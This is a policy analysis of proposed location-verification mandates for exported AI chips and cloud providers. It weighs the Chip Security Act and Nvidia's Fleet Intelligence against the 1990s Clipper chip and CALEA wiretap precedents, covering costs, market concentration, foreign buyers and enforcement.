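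The figure of 100,000 is little help in estimating how many smuggled chips the tool might catch, because smugglers probably wouldn't have installed it voluntarily. The new requirement could reach less willing customers, since a neocloud that refused might lose access to Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia would still be monitoring its own customers, a conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid by using an independent body. Nvidia could also relax the requirement whenever political pressure eased.

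In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, but at the hearing on 3 December 2026 he told Scott he believed smuggling was taking place. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he said it happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers and they had supplied finished systems to data centres and cloud providers. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang replied that the final users were not his customers and that it was hard to know who they were.

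This limits what Nvidia can do by itself. A neocloud that deals with Nvidia regularly has a reason to install Fleet Intelligence, but a shell company that buys servers from a distributor may never speak to Nvidia. A legal requirement for every exported chip would cover both, at least until the shell company disconnected the servers. Huang also conceded that some customers or countries might not accept the tool.

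The senators were not satisfied with voluntary measures. Scott asked whether the government could trust such companies with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He complained about Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, three of the five countries in the new rule. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also blamed the government for letting Nvidia put profits before national security. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

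In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the committee he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone. He offered to share information and work with the government, but his written statement did not mention the Chip Security Act.

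## Are AI chipmakers and cloud providers like the carriers?

AI hardware is a more concentrated business than telephone switches were in the 1990s. Five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a critique of the Chip Security Act from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

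Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Five switch makers accounted for more than 90 per cent of American telephone lines, so their market scored at least 1,620. That is the score if the five split 90 per cent equally, and any unequal split would score higher.

Chip designers score higher on the index. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Google designed the chips that provide almost 4 million of those, so its share of the market as a designer is about 20 per cent. Nvidia's share is larger, since it supplied most of the computing power of the other four big owners. If Nvidia had 60 per cent and AMD, Amazon and Huawei split the remaining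 20 equally, the index would be 60² + 20² + 3 × 6.7², or about 4,100. If Nvidia had only 40 per cent, the index would still be about 2,500.

Ownership is less concentrated. Google's 25 per cent share contributes 625 points. If the other four companies split their 46 per cent equally, they would add 529, for a total of about 1,150 before counting the smaller owners. All these figures are rough, because the upper end of a typical Epoch estimate is about twice the lower end.

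When a market has only a few suppliers, officials know whom to regulate, but the suppliers may still not know who their customers really are. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, despite TSMC's near-monopoly. Nvidia has a similar difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that four or five customers brought in about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Those customers' identities are presumably not in doubt, so the search for smugglers has to focus on the customers behind the other half.

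### Where the resemblance breaks down

The factors that separated Clipper from CALEA give a mixed answer for AI hardware.

| Factor | Clipper | Carriers under CALEA | AI chipmakers | Cloud providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | None | Legal duty on every carrier | Export licences, with a location duty before Congress | Licences to serve Chinese companies on a large scale |
| Concentration | One telephone maker, but many sellers of encryption | A few switch makers | Five main designers | Five companies own 71 per cent of computing power |
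| Regulator | None for sales at home | FCC and the states | BIS, for exports | BIS, through the chips |
| Who pays | Buyers, plus federal orders | Government and carriers | The companies | The companies |
| Substitutes | Other encryption, or none | Hardly any | Huawei | Other clouds, including Chinese ones |
| Foreign customers | Vital | Unimportant | The only ones affected | Vital to some providers |
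| Effect on the user | Government could decrypt calls | Police could tap calls, as before | Somebody checks where the chip is | Provider checks who the customer is |

In the earlier cases, a legal duty was the main reason a feature was installed, and chipmakers already face something close to one. The government can stop a sale by refusing an export licence, a power the FBI never had over switch makers. The Chip Security Act would add a real duty for exported chips. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace on 3 December 2026 that there was up to a 65 per cent chance of Congress passing at least a couple of the pending chip measures. That day Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully. If Congress passes a location requirement, Nvidia will probably argue over the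 details and then obey, as the carriers did.

The two industries have different regulators. The FCC could decide that a wiretap function was too expensive, or let a carrier recover its costs through telephone rates. A chipmaker has nowhere comparable to take such a complaint. But BIS can act much faster. Its cloud rule took effect four days after the announcement, while the argument over the CALEA standard lasted almost six years.

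Chipmakers are most like switch makers in that they can add the feature through software. The FBI paid five manufacturers for wiretap programs that carriers then loaded into existing switches. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia likewise built its location check as an optional update for customers to install. Under CALEA, getting carriers to load and activate the software took much longer than writing it. A location check has the same weakness if chip owners have to install it, although new chips could come with it already running.

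### What each unit would cost

Nobody has offered AI companies anything like the $500 million that Congress authorised for the carriers. Whether that matters depends on how expensive the mandated feature is compared with the product.

AT&T's Clipper telephone had a list price of $1,295, and a programmed Clipper chip initially cost $26, or 2 per cent of that. The country had about 138 million telephone lines and 20,000 landline switches, an average of 6,900 lines a switch. If we assume that a switch cost $200 a line, the average switch cost $1.38 million. Congress authorised a sum equal to $25,000 a switch, or 1.8 per cent of that price. The share would double if switches cost $100 a line.

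An H100 costs about $25,000, judging by rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, which values 1,700 of them at $42.5 million. IAPS estimates that the software for a location check would cost under $1 million, and its highest estimate for landmark servers is $12.5 million a year. Together they would cost up to $63.5 million over five years, or $63.50 per chip if a million chips are exported.

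| Unit | Price | Added cost | Share of price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clipper telephone | $1,295 | $26 | 2.0% |
| CALEA switch | $1.38 million (assumed) | $25,000 | 1.8% |
| AI chip | $25,000 | $63.50 | 0.25% |

These figures leave out the cost of the staff who run the system, which was the larger expense for Clipper. Setting up the escrow system and running it for five years would have cost $94 million, or more than $10,000 for each of the FBI's 9,000 telephones. That is about eight times the price of the telephone. A location scheme would also need staff to keep a register, follow up suspicious results and inspect data centres. If the staff cost $50 million a year, the total would rise to about $314 per chip, or 1.3 per cent of the chip's price. If the scheme covered only 100,000 chips, the share would be 12.5 per cent. Clipper was so expensive per telephone because few were sold. A compulsory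 check would avoid this problem unless exports collapsed.

Even a hardware change need not cost much per chip. CSIS says that designing a leading AI chip costs over $500 million, and is likely to exceed $700 million for the newest generation. If a security mechanism added 10 per cent to a $700 million design budget and the company sold a million chips, each chip would cost $70 more. The two or three years needed for a major design change would be a bigger problem.

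Losing a few customers could easily cost Nvidia more than all of this. If the company keeps $12,500 from each chip after production costs, losing one sale in 200 because of the check would cost it about as much as it spent on software and servers. So the lack of public money is a much less serious objection than it would have been for the carriers, and foreign customers' reaction matters much more.

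### Customers abroad

Foreign switch makers had to adapt to CALEA because their American customers needed equipment they could legally use. With AI chips, the United States is the seller, and the customers who have to accept the check are abroad and may be able to buy elsewhere.

For now, customers have few alternatives to American chips. Four of the five main AI chip designers in Epoch's data are American, and the fifth is Huawei. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and foreign chips they rented. Huawei had recently overtaken Nvidia as their main supplier, largely because official Nvidia exports to China had paused. So customers will buy from Huawei when they cannot buy from Nvidia, but a Malaysian cloud company with a choice might not switch just to avoid a location check, and Huawei might not have enough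 chips to sell it.

That could change quickly. Transformer reported in 2025 that China planned to triple its production of AI chips the following year. By contrast, the 1990s encryption market already had plenty of alternatives when Clipper appeared.

Chinese officials have objected, but the checks are directed against China, so their objections are poor evidence of how anyone else will respond. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked or turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026, when US legislators moved to put three chip measures into the defence bill, Beijing denounced American restrictions as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

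CSIS looks for better evidence in the arms trade. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because they feared US control through its software. They also worried about rising costs and wanted more strategic independence, so it is hard to know how much the software mattered. CSIS expects French, German, Dutch or Israeli chipmakers to benefit from similar fears. They may eventually benefit, but none of the five main designers is based in those countries.

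Nvidia's decision to require its Fleet Intelligence tool at neoclouds outside the United States will more directly test the industry's warnings about lost trust. Those warnings will look exaggerated if customers accept the requirement and keep ordering, but supporters of a legal mandate will have to take them much more seriously if customers start ordering from Huawei.

### Cloud providers keep the hardware

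A chipmaker gives up its product when it sells it, but a cloud provider still owns the machine while the customer uses it, which makes cloud providers much more like carriers. Both have a continuing relationship with each customer and send a bill. Both can also change equipment the customer never sees, such as a chip or a telephone switch, without asking anyone to install anything.

A few of these companies also supply the developers that governments care most about. OpenAI rents its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A duty on these five companies would therefore cover most of the computing power that two of the leading AI developers use. Google's and Meta's AI divisions presumably use mostly their parent companies' chips, and Meta has no cloud business, so the duty would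 not work the same way for them.

Several critics of chip tracking would prefer to regulate the cloud. Hoefer (2025), a lobbyist who specialises in AI, argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a chip in Singapore would have the same location whether it served an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. He recommends better vetting of customers and closer monitoring of cloud services. CSIS makes a similar proposal and compares it with the duty of banks to verify their customers. The comparison is good because cloud providers, like banks, already need to know a lot about a customer to be paid.

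But the carriers' duty was easier. The police decided whom to investigate, and the carrier had to tap that one named subscriber after receiving a court order. Under the new cloud rule, the provider has to work out for itself whether a customer's ultimate parent company is in China. A shell company can lie to a cloud provider as easily as to an exporter. The provider may not deal with the final user at all, since cloud companies also rent from one another. Epoch notes that Microsoft gets some of its computing power from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers.

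The concentration figures also make cloud providers look more like telephone carriers than they are. About 24 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or nearly 5 million H100-equivalents, is neither in China nor owned by the five big American companies. That is enough to reach the cloud rule's threshold of about 760 H100s more than 6,000 times, though there are far fewer than 6,000 providers to watch because large companies such as CoreWeave own some of it. A Chinese developer that Microsoft turned away could still try other providers, whereas a telephone subscriber in 1994 usually had no other carrier.

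### The case that it is Clipper again

Nvidia itself drew the comparison with Clipper in August 2025, a few days after the Chinese regulator's summons. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* called Clipper a "debacle" that had created central points of weakness and undermined users' confidence. It likened a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer.

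CSIS calls the parallels between Clipper and the Chip Security Act "striking", mainly because both could let foreign competitors advertise themselves as more trustworthy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law adds that manufacturers would sell the same chips at home and to allies. An attacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might therefore locate, or even disable, chips in military systems or critical infrastructure.

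The critics' history of Clipper is doubtful in places. The flaw discovered in 1994 let users shut the government out, but the center describes it as allowing unauthorised access through the chip's back door. The closest equivalent for AI chips would be a smuggler fooling the location check, which would be a problem for the government but wouldn't harm honest customers. Many of the 143 foreign encryption products that a trade group counted in June 1993 must have been on sale before Clipper became public, though CSIS says that European and Asian companies began offering alternatives in response to it.

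*The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from the bill's supporters, responds to the comparison with Clipper. It says that a ping-based check needs no new hardware, cannot read the customer's data, and would be an open process run by companies, whereas Clipper was a secret government programme. The point about data is the most important, because stolen Clipper keys could have exposed the contents of private calls, while stolen location records would reveal roughly which region a chip was in. The point about secrecy is only partly right, because the White House announced Clipper publicly and kept only its cipher secret.

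The supporters also quote Reber as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Reber had written "optional software features", but the fact sheet left out "optional". The omission matters because the act would make location checks compulsory, and a check that a smuggler could decline would be nearly useless. Nvidia has since moved away from Reber's position by telling foreign neoclouds that they must use Fleet Intelligence as a condition of doing business.

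Clipper failed because buyers gained nothing from the access feature and were free to choose other products. Buyers of AI chips also gain nothing from a location check, except perhaps permission to buy the chip. The comparison with Clipper would be much stronger if they could get an equally good chip without the check.

### The case for a narrow duty

Supporters describe the act as a limited requirement on a few companies, which is how Congress eventually presented CALEA. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, points out that Nvidia already offers customers location monitoring and argues that only a mandatory standard is missing. Dorsey, who had recently been a policy analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, also says companies could choose the most suitable method. That may be optimistic because, under the text approved in committee, the Commerce Department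 would decide what to require.

The argument for a common standard is strong. In 1992 no telephone company wanted to spend money on wiretap features that its competitors could leave out. Similarly, if Nvidia alone insists on tracking, a customer who dislikes it can buy from AMD. A law would impose the same duty on both companies but not on Huawei, so it could stop American chipmakers from losing such customers to each other, but not to Huawei.

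The act is also narrow, covering data-centre chips but not consumer hardware, according to CSIS. Millions of ordinary computer owners therefore have no reason to oppose it. The FBI's 1992 proposals and the 2016 encryption bill each threatened so many companies that those companies united in opposition. The chip industry opposed the Chip Security Act, but the bill passed its House committee with no votes against.

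The comparison between chipmakers and carriers is less convincing on enforcement. The government can easily find Nvidia and punish it for exporting a chip without the required mechanism. But the carriers bound by CALEA kept operating their switches for years, whereas a chipmaker has to detect what a buyer does with a chip after the sale. The buyer may have bought it through several intermediaries and can disconnect the server.

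In their fact sheet, supporters reassure customers that companies would keep the location data and notify officials only if they found credible evidence of diversion. But they also quote David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. If Sacks was right, leaving those companies to judge the evidence is a serious weakness. The independent body that CSET recommended would help, but it would also make the scheme look less like an ordinary company service and more like government surveillance, at least to some foreign buyers.

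### The 1996 bargain on better terms

The AI rules also resemble the key recovery policy of 1996, because the government again controls permission to export, which companies want. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case for using that power as an incentive in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. The precedent he cites, though, is from 2016, when BIS exempted data from many export restrictions if its owner encrypted it strongly enough. The big cloud companies now advertise services that meet the standard.

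Burga wrote while the AI Diffusion Rule still let a company in most countries import 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. He proposed cutting this to 200 in places where smuggling was a particular risk, but keeping the limit of 1,700 for chips with approved security features. A customer there that used its full allowance could then buy 1,500 more chips a year, worth $37.5 million, if the chips had those features. Location checks for all 1,700 would cost about $108,000, at $63.50 a chip, so a chipmaker would have a strong reason to provide them.

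Burga's proposal would correct the worst mistake of 1996, when companies received their reward for a plan before they had built anything. BIS would have to approve a chip's security features before the exporter received the benefit, and could withdraw approval if somebody found a way around them.

The government's power over exports also suits its current purpose better than its purpose in 1996. It was then using export controls to influence what encryption people used everywhere, including in the United States, where it had no authority to restrict sales. A location check helps enforce the export controls themselves, so companies cannot object, as they did in the 1990s, that the condition has little to do with the licence.

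But the 2016 precedent is weaker than Burga suggests. The rule rewarded customers for having their data encrypted, which they already wanted. An honest owner gains little from a location check, so the government has to provide the entire reward. If officials allow exports without the check, the reason to accept it disappears. This happened to key recovery in 1998, when most 56-bit products no longer needed a recovery plan for export.

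This has already happened once with AI chips, when the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and Burga's two limits lost their legal basis. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, told Transformer that location verification made sense only if the government cared about restricting China's access to chips, and that it might not care for much longer. The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries has since restored some of the government's bargaining power. A statute would be harder to abandon than a BIS rule, but even the Chip Security Act would do little about chips that the government had decided to let China buy.

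### Checking, reporting and switching off

The answer also depends on what the chip or the provider has to do. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on a chip's location from checks on its user, a distinction that is also useful for mandates.

A location check burdens honest customers the least because it costs little, doesn't reveal what work the chip is doing, and leaves the chip running if something goes wrong. Burga generally opposes forcing companies to install security features that are still under development, but he considers it reasonable to require timing checks because existing chips can perform them. Under this mandate, chipmakers would be in a fairly similar position to the switch makers of the 1990s. The main difference is that a smuggler can take the chip offline, whereas a suspect could not unplug the telephone company's switch.

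A usage report is more intrusive, and it matters who has to make it. The original Chip Security Act required officials to study mechanisms that could verify a chip's workload. If Nvidia had to report what its customers were computing, foreign companies would have good reason to fear for their trade secrets, and the comparison with Clipper would be much more persuasive. A cloud provider already knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Reporting that to the government would be closer to a telephone company supplying call records. The provider would still lose some customers, but it would not need new access to their work.

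A remote shut-off would be the most useful against smuggling and the hardest to defend. A 2024 proposal from the research group RAND, described by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, would let a chip perform only a limited amount of processing before its owner had to renew a licence. Unlike any of the location checks, this limit would eventually stop a chip from working even if a smuggler disconnected it.

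Mistakes would do much more harm, however. If 10,000 exported chips failed to reply one month for innocent reasons, a location check would only give officials more inquiries to make. If those chips shut down automatically, honest customers could lose the use of $250 million worth of hardware. Whoever controlled the licences would also have power over data centres around the world, and a thief who stole the keys might disable many of them at once. Reber's warning about a single point of failure applies fully to this kind of mandate but only weakly to a location check.

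The Chip Security Act does not require a shut-off, but critics had some reason to worry about what might follow. The Senate bill, as introduced, ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and CSIS describes a second phase in which officials could have required additional mechanisms within two years. In the 1990s, officials privately called the telephone wiretap bill a "beachhead" for a later law on encryption. Congress never passed that later law, but a foreign customer deciding whether to buy thousands of chips may not want to rely on Congress stopping at the first law again.

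Cloud providers can already cut off a customer by closing its account. Few people would call this a back door, because the customer knows that the provider owns the machines and can refuse to rent them.
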